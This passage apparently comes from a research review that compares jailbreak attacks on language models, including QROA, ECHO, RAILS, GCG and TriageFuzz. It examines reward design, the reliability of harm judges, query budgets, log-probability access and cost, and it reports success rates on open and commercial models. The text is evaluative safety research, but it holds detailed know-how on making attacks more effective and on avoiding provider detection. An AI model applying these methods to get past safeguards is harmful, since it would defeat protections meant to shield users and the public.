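The comparison may also favour the harm classifier. Jawad and colleagues' standard test of whether a reply is harmful uses a classifier from the same source as the reward. A search that maximises a classifier's score will do well when the same classifier judges the result, even when the classifier is wrong. They also reviewed replies by hand and with GPT-4o, but for this comparison they give only one success rate per reward.

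Wu and colleagues report a much larger effect and use separate judges. They tested ECHO, a search that makes small edits to the words of the request, such as replacing a word with a synonym or swapping two neighbouring words, and develops several promising prompts in parallel. ECHO is closely related to suffix search but changes the request itself. They ran the same search on Llama-2-7B with each of four scorers, using 100 AdvBench requests and up to 1,000 queries per request.

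| Scorer | What earns a high score | HarmBench success | Mean StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing (the score is a random number) | 1% | 0.062 |
| Keywords | Repeating words from the request | 2% | 0.099 |
| Agreeing opening | A high probability of one short stock phrase | 8% | 0.253 |
| HarmSig | Harmful content in the whole reply | 59% | 0.793 |

The gap between 8% and 59% is about nine times its standard error, so chance cannot explain it. Nor can computing time, since running times were similar, at 74 to 82 seconds per request. The agreeing-opening scorer even had more access than HarmSig, because it used log-probabilities while HarmSig used only text. The low result for keywords suggests that replies often mentioned the topic without helping the attacker.

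The comparison may favour HarmSig, because Wu and colleagues tuned the mix of edits to maximise its score and then used that mix with all four scorers. Another of their experiments provides a partial check. A simpler search, without the tuned mix and two other refinements, still reached 48% with HarmSig. The tuning therefore explains little of HarmSig's own success, although it may have held back the other scorers. Wu and colleagues never tuned the edits for the agreeing opening.

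A more serious limitation is the opening itself. Wu and colleagues describe their proxy as GCG's exact objective, but it is a short phrase that does not mention the request, whereas GCG's target sentence repeats the request. Other results for Llama-2-7B also suggest that an agreement-based reward can do far better than 8%. In Wu and colleagues' comparison of attacks, DSN, which rewards agreement and penalises refusal words, succeeded on 54.42% of the full set of 520 requests. But its mean StrongREJECT score was 0.385, about half of HarmSig's 0.793. A better agreement reward therefore comes close to HarmSig on a yes-or-no measure, and the clearer difference is in how useful the replies are. Even that comparison somewhat favours HarmSig, because StrongREJECT, like HarmSig's reward, is a graded measure of harm.

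A good reward is not enough if the search is poor. With HarmSig as the scorer, a search that repeatedly edited only its best prompt reached 21%. Simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse prompt to avoid getting stuck, reached 5%, less than the 8% that the full search reached with the agreeing opening as its reward.

Gradient-based attacks also benefit from a reward that scores the whole reply. Geisler and colleagues kept GCG's search but replaced its objective with the average harm score of the model's replies, which is the score $S$ with a language-model judge as $f$. This roughly doubled the success rate on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They also attacked a Llama 3 model protected by circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model to disrupt harmful output as it forms. The new objective raised the success rate there from 2% to 50%, so the defence was much weaker than the result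 with the old objective had suggested.

Beyer and colleagues provide some evidence against the idea that finely graded harm scores help a search. They ran five attacks on four open models, including GCG and a variant by Geisler and colleagues, and sampled many replies at each step. They found that many common optimisation strategies mostly make refusals rarer and have little effect on how harmful the other replies are. If that holds generally, a reward that reliably detects refusals would provide most of the guidance a search can use. ECHO may be an exception because some of its edits ask for more detail, which lets the search directly change the content of replies that comply.

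### Working prompts that the proxy misses

In ECHO, the scorer both guides the search and picks the final prompt. A random scorer would usually fail to pick a working prompt even if the search had found one. The experiment does not show how much of the difference between scorers comes from guiding the search and how much from picking the prompt.

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) compares RAILS, an attack that doesn't use gradients, with GCG, which does. RAILS swaps suffix tokens at random and continues from the version that makes the model most likely to begin its reply by agreeing, so it needs access to log-probabilities. On Llama-2-7B, with the same suffix length and the same compute budget of 250,000 evaluations, the basic RAILS search succeeded on 42±4% of requests and GCG on 45±5%, so gradients made no clear difference at this budget.

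The full version of RAILS reached a success rate of 80±2%. It stores candidates from the search, has the model answer 100 of them, and uses a harm classifier to select the ones that work. It then makes up to 20 final attempts, but a single attempt still reached 78±3%, so the extra attempts explain little of the gain. The full version also uses a stricter proxy, which gives no credit for later words of the opening until the model's most likely reply has the earlier ones right. Without the stricter proxy, the success rate was 77±1%.

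Most of the rise from 42% therefore comes from checking stored candidates against the model's actual replies. For roughly a third of the requests, the search seems to have found a working suffix that the proxy did not rank first. When Nurlanov and colleagues selected the candidates to check using only the proxy, many were nearly identical, and about 78% of requests had a working suffix among them. Including the best suffixes from randomly chosen stages of the search raised this share to 86%.

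The difference between 80% and 45% does not show that RAILS is a better search method than GCG, because Nurlanov and colleagues did not give GCG a selection stage, even though it also produces many candidates. The ablation does support their narrower conclusion that, on this model, closing the gap between the proxy and the aim mattered more than having gradients.

*TACS* (Xiao, 2026) reports the same mismatch in gradient-based search on Llama-3-8B. It tracks both the success rate and the loss, which falls as the target opening becomes more likely. During a 500-step run of GCG, the loss kept falling after about step 350, but the success rate hardly improved. The same happened with GJO, a GCG variant with a less restrictive objective. Both still had room to improve, since GCG ended at a 20.5% success rate and GJO at 61.5%. Xiao calls the mismatch "selection-stage reward hacking", where reward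 hacking is the general term for raising a score without achieving what it is supposed to measure. *Snare* (2026) reports a more extreme case, where a defence kept the success rate at 0% while the attacker's average loss fell over thousands of steps.

Xiao's remedy, TACS, still relies on the likelihood of the opening rather than a harm judge, but it gives extra weight to the first tokens and prefers candidates that seem to leave room for improvement at the next step. This raised success to 96.0%. Part of the mismatch in these runs therefore came from always keeping the candidate with the lowest current loss, and using the same proxy better removed much of it. Xiao's experiment used a target of only two tokens and one suffix for all 200 test requests, so its GCG result is not comparable with those from searches that optimise a separate suffix for each request.

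### What makes a reward useful

These experiments provide the strongest evidence for using a reward that matches the attacker's aim, but they also show why such a reward may not be enough at the start of a search. If the model refuses every time, the harm score is always zero, while the likelihood of an agreeing opening can still rise from one suffix to the next. Geisler and colleagues faced this problem because a safety-trained model initially gives harmful replies too rarely to sample them efficiently. Their method therefore adds a ready-made agreeing reply, or one from an earlier successful attack, to the replies it uses to estimate the objective. The old proxy, the likelihood of an agreeing reply, helps start the search, and the judge's scores on actual replies correct it.

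A reward can also hide progress by giving different failures the same score. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a system with an input filter in front of the model. If a blocked request and a refusal written by the model earn the same score, the search cannot detect that it has got past the filter. The paper therefore gives blocked requests the worst score and allows intermediate scores for replies the model generates. It also counts empty replies and unreadable judge outputs as failures, so that a technical fault is not scored as a successful attack.

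Partial credit seems to matter less when success is common. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests several rewards on Qwen3-8B, a newer model than those in the other ablations. The attack uses a multi-turn conversation instead of a token search, and it succeeded in 82% of cases with a yes-or-no reward, 88% with a judge's score from 0 to 10, and 96% with the paper's own reward. Choosing actions at random already succeeded in 64% of cases, so the attack had many successes to learn from even with the yes-or-no reward. In another conversational attack, from *David vs. Goliath* (2026), removing the graded part of the reward lowered success from 67.0% to 58.5%. Both effects are much smaller than the differences in ECHO's experiment, where random scoring almost never led to a success.

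Grading can also reduce noise. A score between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu$ has a variance of at most $\mu(1-\mu)$, and a yes-or-no score always has exactly that variance. It is therefore the noisiest possible score for a given mean. By a standard approximation, the number of replies needed per suffix to tell two suffixes apart is

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}{\Delta^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the two suffixes' scores, and $\Delta$ is the difference between their means. The constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If two suffixes succeed in 30% and 40% of replies, a yes-or-no reward needs about 350 replies per suffix. A graded reward with the same means but standard deviations of 0.2 needs about 63, so a budget of 25,000 calls would cover about 400 suffixes instead of 70. This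 advantage disappears if the graded scorer is erratic or gives both suffixes nearly the same average.

The main ablations used open models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. None tested a current commercial system with separate filters on its input and output. The advantage of scoring actual replies appears on several models and with different search methods, so it is probably not specific to one model or method, but its size could be very different on newer systems.

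The compute an attack needs depends on the attacker's access as well as on the scorer. An attacker who sees log-probabilities can follow RAILS and use an exact, low-compute proxy for hundreds of thousands of evaluations and a judge for only the last hundred candidates. An attacker who sees only replies has no such low-compute first stage, because every score requires a full reply from the target.

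## Studies of how success is judged

Researchers rarely read every reply an attack produces. An automated judge classifies replies as successes or failures, so its errors affect the reported success rate. These errors matter more when the judge also supplies the reward.

### How a search collects its judge's mistakes

Suppose a search receives 1,000 refusals and 10 harmful replies, and the judge counts all 10 harmful replies and 5% of the refusals as successes. Then 50 of the 60 replies that the search keeps are false successes. The search then builds new suffixes from the ones that produced those replies, so later rounds may produce more refusals that mislead the judge in the same way.

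QROA is exposed to this problem because the same classifier supplies its reward and labels its results. Jawad and colleagues cite an accuracy of 92% for the classifier, higher than GPT-4's 87.4%, but accuracy alone does not show how often a flagged reply is harmful. Suppose the classifier misjudges 8% of harmful replies and 8% of harmless ones. Its flags would be right 92% of the time if half of all replies were harmful, but only about 10% of the time if one reply in 100 were harmful, as might happen early in a search.

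The researchers' checks by hand and with GPT-4o offer some protection against false successes, but the paper reports no separate success rate for either check, so it is unclear how many they caught.

Newer attacks still use the same judge to guide the attacker and to decide whether the attack has succeeded. One example is *ATTCK-R* (2026), which describes an attack that runs over a long conversation. To choose a judge, the researchers compared three language models with human labels on 279 conversations. The models' F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are right with the share of violations found, were 86%, 66% and 62%. The researchers used the best model, but it still made errors that a search could exploit.

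### What ASR@20% measures

QROA's main measure, ASR@20%, counts a request as a success if its best suffix works in at least 20% of repeated trials. A suffix that works 6 times in 30 counts the same as one that works every time, which makes the attack look more reliable than it is. QROA's ASR@20% on Vicuna-7B is 84%, but the share of single calls that succeed could be anywhere from about 17% to 87%.

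The threshold is still meaningful because an attacker can send the same prompt again. If each try has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is $1 - 0.8^n$, which is 67% for five tries and 89% for ten. An attacker who can retry freely may not mind a suffix that usually fails. If the provider suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests, the success rate on the first try matters much more.

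### The 30-trial test

To validate a candidate suffix, QROA sends it to the target 30 times and tests whether its average score is convincingly above 20%. The test statistic is

$$Z = \frac{\bar{s} - 0.2}{\hat{\sigma}/\sqrt{30}},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average of the 30 scores and $\hat{\sigma}$ is their standard deviation. At the 10% level, a one-sided test requires $Z$ to exceed 1.28. If every score is 0 or 1, nine successes give an average of 0.30 and a $Z$ of about 1.2, so the suffix fails. Ten successes give an average of 0.33 and a $Z$ of about 1.5, so it passes. The pseudocode in the paper uses the wrong tail of the distribution and would accept suffixes that score far below 20%, but the text makes the intention clear.

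Chance has a large effect on a result from only 30 trials:

| True success rate of the suffix | Chance of at least 6 successes in 30 | Chance of at least 10 successes in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 57% | 6% |
| 30% | 92% | 41% |
| 40% | 99% | 82% |

The test is strict for a single suffix. A suffix with a true success rate of 10% passes about once in 2,000 tests, and one with a true rate of 30% fails more often than it passes. ASR@20% is much easier to meet because it requires only 6 successes.

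However, QROA may test many candidates, because a suffix can join the list after only a call or two. It then picks the one with the highest $Z$. Suppose there are 20 candidates and each truly works 20% of the time. Each has a 6% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 72%, and the one picked will then have succeeded in at least 33% of its trials. If all 20 work only 10% of the time, the best still has a 78% chance of reaching 6 successes in 30 trials, although the chance that any reaches 10 is only about 1%.

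The usual remedy is to choose the winner and then measure its success rate with new calls. Jawad and colleagues do not say whether they calculated ASR@20% from new trials or from the same ones that selected the suffix. If they reused the trials, the strict test would still have excluded most poor suffixes, so the inflation would mainly affect suffixes close to the threshold.

Testing on few requests adds further uncertainty. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) lists small datasets among the sources of noise that can make fair comparisons of attacks and defences impossible. QROA's main experiments used 50 requests, so a result of 84% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points, even if every label is correct.

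### Human checks of automated judges

ECHO avoids the most direct overlap by using separate judges to score its final results. Wu and colleagues also had two annotators read 200 replies from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-13B without seeing any automated scores. The HarmBench classifier counted 71.0% of the replies as successes, and the annotators counted 70.5% and 72.5%.

The classifier also agreed with the annotators on 94.5% and 91.5% of individual replies, which matters because similar totals could hide errors that cancel out. These figures imply that it flagged 142 replies and that the annotators confirmed 136 and 135 of them, so about 95% of its flags were right. This is good evidence that most of ECHO's reported successes on these two models were harmful answers.

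The check covered only the top-ranked prompt for each request. ECHO's highest success rates count a request as successful if any of 25 stored prompts works, which gives the attack more chances to succeed and the judge more chances to be wrong. On Gemma-3-12B, the HarmBench success rate rose from 52.69% with one prompt to 81.54% with 25 and 89.23% with 100. Between 25 and 100 prompts, the mean StrongREJECT score rose only from 0.702 to 0.730.

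Wu and colleagues explain that Gemma often gave replies with little detail, which the HarmBench classifier tends to count as successes but StrongREJECT scores low. Some of the later successes may therefore have been little use to an attacker. However, trying more prompts does not always produce a mistaken success. On Llama-2-7B, about 19% of requests had no flagged reply even with 100 prompts.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), a much larger audit, found far worse performance. It collected human labels for 6,642 replies that five attack methods had drawn from four open models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four automated judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy was lowest, at about 45%, on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to direct requests, and highest, at 58%, on those from a 27-billion-parameter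 Gemma model.

Schwinn and colleagues saved effort by labelling only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which removed the plain refusals that most judges get right. Their figures therefore describe the harder cases that remained, not replies in general. The near-chance result still matters for search attacks because a search keeps flagged replies.

By the paper's counts, annotators rated only 1,437 of the flagged replies as harmful, or about 22%. The paper prints the percentages in reverse, but it also reports that higher harm ratings were less common, which supports the counts. The share is low partly because of the attacks in the sample. One of them, Best-of-N, randomly changes characters in a prompt, tries up to 10,000 versions and keeps the reply a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison it had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after Schwinn and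 colleagues multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that were correct.

The audit also included GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG by Geisler and colleagues that uses a judge's scores as its reward. On Llama-3.1-8B, the judge JailJudge scored a harmful reply from this attack above a harmless one only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 64% for ordinary GCG. The gap is consistent with judge-guided search finding replies that mislead judges, but this is a single attack and the gap could have other causes. Some of the improvement that Geisler and colleagues reported for their reward could therefore be judge error.

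Human ratings of the flagged replies stayed roughly level as the attacks progressed. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that the attacks may be optimising for quirks of the judge that have little to do with real harm. Their data are not enough to tell whether this is true, because they labelled only flagged replies, and a search could make harmful replies much more frequent without making each flagged reply any worse.

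Adding more judges may not solve the problem. For several requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, so they seem to share some weaknesses. A second automated check, such as QROA's use of GPT-4o, therefore provides limited reassurance. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first, since they are less likely to all be wrongly flagged.

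Judges can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies from HarmBench's validation set. The HarmBench classifier found 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of its flags were right. Three small language models found only 6% to 65% of the harmful replies, though 81% to 94% of their flags were right. Gao did not tune their instructions, so better wording might have improved their results. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that minor changes that left a reply just as harmful could raise a judge's false negative rate (the share of harmful replies it misses) by up to 24 percentage points.

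Gao also recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision. With the classifier's precision of 83.5%, a reported success rate of 80% becomes 67%. However, precision depends on how common harmful replies are. Gao's figures imply that the classifier wrongly flags about 16% of harmless replies. If only one reply in ten is harmful, its precision falls to about 40%. The correction is therefore reliable only if researchers measure precision on replies from the attack they are testing, as Wu and colleagues did.

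Other such checks have supported the automated results. In *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026), a majority vote of five annotators gave success rates of 88% on OpenAI's o1-mini and 84% on o3-mini, which the paper describes as slightly lower than the automated judge's figures. In *SynChain* (2026), which tests attacks on AI agents that operate computers, the judge agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 runs, and all four disagreements were false positives. That judge had access to a log of the agent's actions, which is firmer evidence than the wording of a reply.

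Even people can't clearly label some replies. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters reviewed 240 replies, chosen partly because automated judges disagreed about them. After discussion, the raters still classed 108 as ambiguous or partial. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the 132 clear cases. If an attack often produces partial answers, its measured success rate therefore depends heavily on how the judge classifies them.

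### Whether the answers are correct

A reply can comply with a harmful request and still be useless. The annotators in Schwinn and colleagues' audit rated the model's willingness to help, so they could count a reply as harmful even if its instructions would fail. Another possible problem appears in the example reply that Jawad and colleagues print for QROA. It lists general steps, then its last paragraph discusses the stray words in the suffix as if they were part of the request.

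Testing the accuracy of harmful answers is difficult and may be dangerous. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used a system prompt or extra training to make Llama 3.1 models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, then applied eight types of jailbreak and checked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as

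$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy before refusal training} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{accuracy before refusal training}}.$$

For models that refused because of a system prompt, the first term is their accuracy without that prompt. The second term counts only questions the jailbroken model tried to answer, so refusals do not raise the tax.

Llama 3.1 70B normally answered 94% of grade-school mathematics problems correctly. When PAIR, the attack that has a second model rewrite the prompt, got past the refusal, the model almost always gave an answer, but it lost as much as 91% of its normal accuracy (the "tax"), leaving only about 8% of the answers right.

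Jailbreaking does not always reduce accuracy. A system prompt telling the model to answer anyway caused no loss of accuracy, and retraining the model to answer caused little. These results also show that learning to refuse had not destroyed the model's knowledge. The losses came from the way some attacks changed the prompt, and were largest for methods that substantially rewrite it, such as PAIR and TAP.

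Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between an attack's success rate and its jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken. GCG and TAP succeeded about equally often on the grade-school problems but had very different taxes. The tax was no smaller in larger models, and it did not consistently increase with problem difficulty.

The tax also appeared when the refusals came from a commercial model's own safety training. Nikolić and colleagues reworded mathematics problems so that they seemed to be about weapons or crime, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. PAIR and TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy was up to 26% lower than on similar problems about unicorns and magic potions. The loss was much smaller than the worst case on Llama, and both models are now old, so the tax on current systems could be quite different.

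A suffix attack leaves the request unchanged, so it may damage the answer less than a full rewrite does, but the suffix adds irrelevant words that can distract the model. Jawad and colleagues did not test QROA on questions with known answers, so its success rates do not show how often the answers would have been correct.

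## Experiments on query budgets, access and cost

An attack's success rate also depends on how many calls the attacker can make to the target model. Jawad and colleagues ran QROA on 50 AdvBench requests with budgets from 5,000 to 30,000 calls per request. The table gives ASR@20%, the share of requests whose best suffix works in at least 20% of repeated trials.

| Calls per request | Falcon-7B | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Vicuna-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-2-7B |
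|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 70% | 66% | 50% | 42% | 24% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 84% | 80% | 62% | 62% | 32% | 18% |
| 15,000 | 86% | 86% | 68% | 70% | 38% | 20% |
| 20,000 | 90% | 90% | 76% | 74% | 42% | 20% |
| 25,000 | 90% | 90% | 78% | 74% | 42% | 24% |
| 30,000 | 92% | 92% | 84% | 74% | 44% | 24% |

The budget appears to cover only the search, so the 30 calls that test each candidate suffix come on top of it.

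### Diminishing returns

On GPT-3.5-Turbo, raising the budget from 5,000 to 10,000 calls added 14 percentage points. Raising it from 20,000 to 30,000 added two points, which is one request out of 50.

Extra successes took many more calls on GPT-4o-mini. In the first 5,000 calls per request, the search solved 12 requests using at most 250,000 calls in total, or at most about 21,000 per success. In the next 5,000, it solved four of the remaining 38 requests, using up to 47,500 calls per success. Between 25,000 and 30,000 calls per request, it used up to 145,000 calls on 29 unsolved requests and solved one.

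Some slowdown is unavoidable, because each success leaves fewer requests to solve. But if every further 5,000 calls had solved the same share of the remaining requests as the first 5,000 did, success at 30,000 calls would have been 81% on GPT-4o-mini and 65% on Llama 2, instead of 44% and 24%. Either the remaining requests are harder than average or the search has stopped making progress on them, and in both cases a larger budget helps less than the early results suggest. Vicuna is a partial exception, because its success rate rose six points in the last step, so 84% may not be the ceiling.

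The paper's abstract claims success rates "exceeding 80%" and names Vicuna, Llama 2, Mistral-Large, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as models tested. In the table, the attack's success rate at the standard budget of 25,000 calls exceeds 80% only on Falcon and GPT-3.5-Turbo, though it also passes 80% on Vicuna at 30,000 calls. The rate levels off at 74% on Qwen and stays below 50% on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 2. The paper reports GPT-4 Turbo separately, with a 48% success rate under the same sampling settings. It gives no success rate for Mistral-Large.

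Two other results in the paper exceed 80% on the more resistant models. A universal suffix scored 90% on GPT-4 Turbo, but only on the 20 requests used to find it. The other result, 82% on Llama 2, came from a run that began with suffixes from a white-box attack.

### Money against queries

In August 2024, Jawad and colleagues compared QROA's cost on an older version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with that of TAP and PAIR, the two attacks in which a second language model rewrites the prompt. Temperature controls how random the replies are, and at 0 the model almost always gives the same reply to the same prompt.

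| Attack | Average calls | Average cost | Cost per call | Temperature | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QROA | 3,600 | $0.43 | $0.00012 | 0.6 | 57% |
| QROA | 1,518 | $0.18 | $0.00012 | 0 | 42% |
| TAP | 23.1 | $1.34 | $0.056 | 0 | 78% |
| PAIR | 37.7 | $0.94 | $0.025 | 0 | 51% |

Token search required many queries but cost little money. TAP cost about 470 times as much per call as QROA, because the attacker pays to use large language models to write and assess each prompt. QROA's cost per call appears to exclude the hardware on which the attacker runs the surrogate and the harm classifier.

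QROA's 57% success rate can't be fairly compared with the other two because it was measured at a higher temperature. At temperature 0, QROA had the lowest success rate of the three attacks. But on HarmBench requests it reached 54% on the same model, compared with 47.7% for TAP and 46.8% for PAIR. The TAP and PAIR figures were taken from HarmBench's own evaluation rather than a new run, so neither comparison establishes which attack succeeds more often.

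The average call counts probably leave out failed searches. At temperature 0, QROA failed on 58% of requests. If each failure had used its full budget and counted towards the average of 1,518 calls, the budget could have been at most about 2,600. But the run at temperature 0.6 averaged 3,600 calls, more than that budget would allow. So the averages must cover only successful searches, unless the two runs had different budgets or failed searches stopped early.

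Counting failed runs could change the cost comparison considerably. With the paper's standard budget of 25,000 calls, they would raise QROA's average at temperature 0.6 to about 12,800 calls and $1.54 per request, or $2.70 per success. Failed runs of TAP and PAIR cost money too, so the table does not show which attack is cheapest overall. The difference in the number of calls is much more certain, because even at temperature 0, QROA's successful searches made about 40 times as many calls as PAIR and 66 times as many as TAP.

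That difference matters to a provider because the price of the calls, 43 cents, is a weak deterrent, but their number is easy to see. The attacker has to send thousands of messages that begin with the same harmful request and differ only in their last few words. At one call per second, 3,600 calls take an hour and 25,000 take about seven hours. TAP's 23 calls are much harder to tell apart from ordinary use, and most of its cost comes from using other models, which the target's provider cannot see.

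Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* that black-box jailbreaking must be query-efficient to be practical, because providers limit how fast users can send requests and repeated failed attempts can get an account suspended. On this view, many published attacks assume more calls than a real attacker could make. The argument applies less to an attacker who can spread the calls over many accounts.

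### What log-probabilities add

Log-probabilities save calls because an attacker can read the probability $p$ of a given opening instead of estimating it from repeated replies. To estimate $p$ with a typical relative error of $r$, an attacker who sees only replies needs about

$$n \approx \frac{1-p}{p\,r^2}$$

replies. For a relative error of 50%, that is nine replies if $p$ is 30%, about 400 if $p$ is 1%, and about 4,000 if $p$ is 0.1%. The advantage is therefore largest at the start of a search, when the wanted replies are rarest, and it shrinks as the suffix improves.

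Like PAL and the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues, a third 2024 attack relied on this kind of access. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues used it to make GPT-3.5 produce exact harmful strings chosen in advance.

The results Jawad and colleagues list for Llama-2-7B give a rough idea of how much each level of access helps an attacker. With a budget of 25,000 calls, GCG reached a 56% success rate using the model's weights, and PAL reached 48% using log-probabilities. QROA reached 24% using only the model's replies and starting from random suffixes.

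If each figure comes from 50 requests, the gap between PAL and QROA is about 2.6 times its standard error, but the one between GCG and PAL could easily be due to chance. These figures suggest that losing access to the target's weights hinders an attacker little, while losing access to its log-probabilities hinders them much more. However, the three attacks also use different rewards and search methods, so access may explain only part of the differences in results.

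*TROPT* (2026), which introduces an open framework for this type of search, supports the first half of that conclusion with a controlled comparison of 14 search methods. It tests them on four open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4. The researchers ran each method three times on each of 15 harmful requests, with about as much computing power as one original GCG run. The methods could read all the model's output scores, and those that needed gradients could compute them on the target itself. For each run, the researchers ranked the methods by the probability that the model would begin its reply by agreeing.

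GCG's average rank was about 4.5, where 1 is best. The best method without gradients was RAL, a random search from the PAL paper, with an average rank of about 5. Differences of less than about 1.5 places were not statistically significant, so RAL roughly matched GCG.

Gradients still helped somewhat. PAL's search rule ranked about third when it used the target's own gradients. RAL, which runs the same search with random numbers in place of the gradient, ranked about two places lower, a significant difference. However, ranks do not measure how many more requests an attacker would solve, because a method can win every run by a small margin. The ranking did agree closely with one based on the harmfulness of the replies (correlation 0.90).

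*TROPT* compares attacks at equal compute, not at an equal number of calls. Its limit allows nearly 190,000 evaluations of an 8-billion-parameter model on a 100-token input, using the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token. That is more than seven times QROA's standard budget, and each evaluation returned an exact score. The comparison shows how well a search can do without gradients when it still has log-probabilities, but it does not test searches that receive only the model's replies.

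Success rates for attacks with log-probability access can also reflect the prompt template rather than the search. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran their random search inside a long, handwritten jailbreak template. When *TROPT* added various published enhancements to one attack on Gemma-3-12B, that template gave the best results. All its suffixes scored above 60% on new requests, but the template accounted for most of the success.

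Wu and colleagues compared scorers and found that more access does not make up for a poor reward. An attacker with log-probabilities can measure precisely how likely the model is to produce a text, but only if that text is chosen in advance. Withholding log-probabilities makes the early part of a search harder, but it does not stop an attacker who can already get some harmful replies and score them.

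### The 82% result on Llama 2

The paper's highest figure for Llama 2 appears to contradict this account of access. Jawad and colleagues report an 82% success rate for their attack on Llama-2-7B at 25,000 calls, compared with 56% for GCG and 48% for PAL. Taken at face value, these figures mean that an attacker who sees only replies did better than one with full access to the model.

However, QROA began that run with the ten GCG suffixes described earlier and adapted them to 50 new requests, so it did not rely on replies alone. The comparison is therefore between GCG starting afresh on each request and QROA starting from GCG's earlier successes. GCG might also have done better if it had started from those ten suffixes, but the paper does not report that test.

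A good starting point can have a large effect. On GPT-3.5 at temperature 0, QROA's success rate rose from 42% to 56% when it started from suffixes that had worked on other requests, and the average number of calls fell from 1,518 to 431. In the *TROPT* experiments on Gemma-3-12B, starting from a handwritten jailbreak more than doubled the median success of the resulting suffixes on new requests, although results varied much more from run to run.

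On Llama 2, the rise from 24% to 82% cannot be credited to the GCG suffixes alone, because Jawad and colleagues also lengthened the suffix and changed the surrogate's token representations. The paper gives inconsistent suffix lengths for this model, so it is unclear how much the length differed between the two runs. It also does not report how often the ten GCG suffixes worked unchanged on the new requests. If they often did, QROA itself would have contributed much less to the 82% than it appears to.

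Jawad and colleagues defend the set-up as practical because the ten suffixes only have to be found once. That is reasonable as far as computation is concerned. If GCG succeeds on 56% of requests with 25,000 evaluations each, ten successes take about 18 attempts, or 450,000 evaluations. Spread over 50 requests, that adds 9,000 evaluations to each, well below the 25,000 calls of the main search.

The objection is that the starting suffixes came from GCG, which an attacker cannot run on a commercial model whose weights are secret. Jawad and colleagues note that the suffixes could instead come from QROA itself. This should have been possible on Llama 2, where QROA succeeded on 24% of 50 requests, giving 12 successes when they needed only 10. A run that started from those suffixes would have shown how well the method works when the attacker sees only the model's replies. Without that run, the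 paper's best evidence on this question is the 24% success rate, which has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points.

### Query counts in 2026

More recent work achieved a much higher success rate on Llama 2 using only the model's replies, without log-probabilities or starting suffixes from another attack. Wu and colleagues' ECHO edits the words of the request itself. It is limited to 1,000 calls per request and used 877 on average. On Llama-2-7B, its top-ranked prompt succeeded on 58% of 520 AdvBench requests, and at least one of its 25 stored prompts succeeded on 78%.

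ECHO made about one twenty-eighth as many calls as QROA's standard budget allows, and its success rate was more than twice as high. These figures don't show that ECHO is 28 times as efficient, because it counts a single harmful reply as a success, whereas QROA requires a suffix to work in at least 20% of repeated trials. Jawad and colleagues also gave Llama 2 a long system prompt telling it to avoid harmful content, which probably made their task harder. ECHO also changes the request, so its result is weak evidence of how many calls a search needs when it can only add tokens at the end.

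The average of 877 calls also depends on the limit the researchers chose. ECHO stops early only when its scorer gives a reply a high harm score, and early stopping saved just 12% of the allowed calls. An attacker could need far fewer calls to find a first working prompt. In a later experiment on 100 requests, a modified search reduced the average from 872 calls to 779. Success with the top-ranked prompt went from 67% to 64%, a difference that could be due to chance.

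When the attacker runs the target model, a search based on replies need not be slow. On Llama-2-7B, ECHO took 82 seconds per request, compared with 126 for GCG. Wu and colleagues did not run a direct search on a commercial interface, which they write would be costly because of the many calls involved. At the price Jawad and colleagues paid for GPT-3.5 in 2024, 877 calls would have cost about 11 cents, but longer replies or a more expensive model could raise that a great deal.

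Chen and colleagues did attack commercial models directly, with far smaller budgets. Their attack, TriageFuzz, uses the internal activity of an open model to identify the parts of a request that seem most likely to cause a refusal, and a language model then rewrites those parts. The attack therefore needs full access to the open model but only replies from the target. The table gives the share of HarmBench requests for which at least one attempt succeeded.

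| Target | TriageFuzz, 10 calls | TriageFuzz, 25 calls | PAIR, 25 calls | TAP, 25 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 68% | 94% | 74% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 84% | 61.5% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.5% | 80.5% | 28% | 24.5% |

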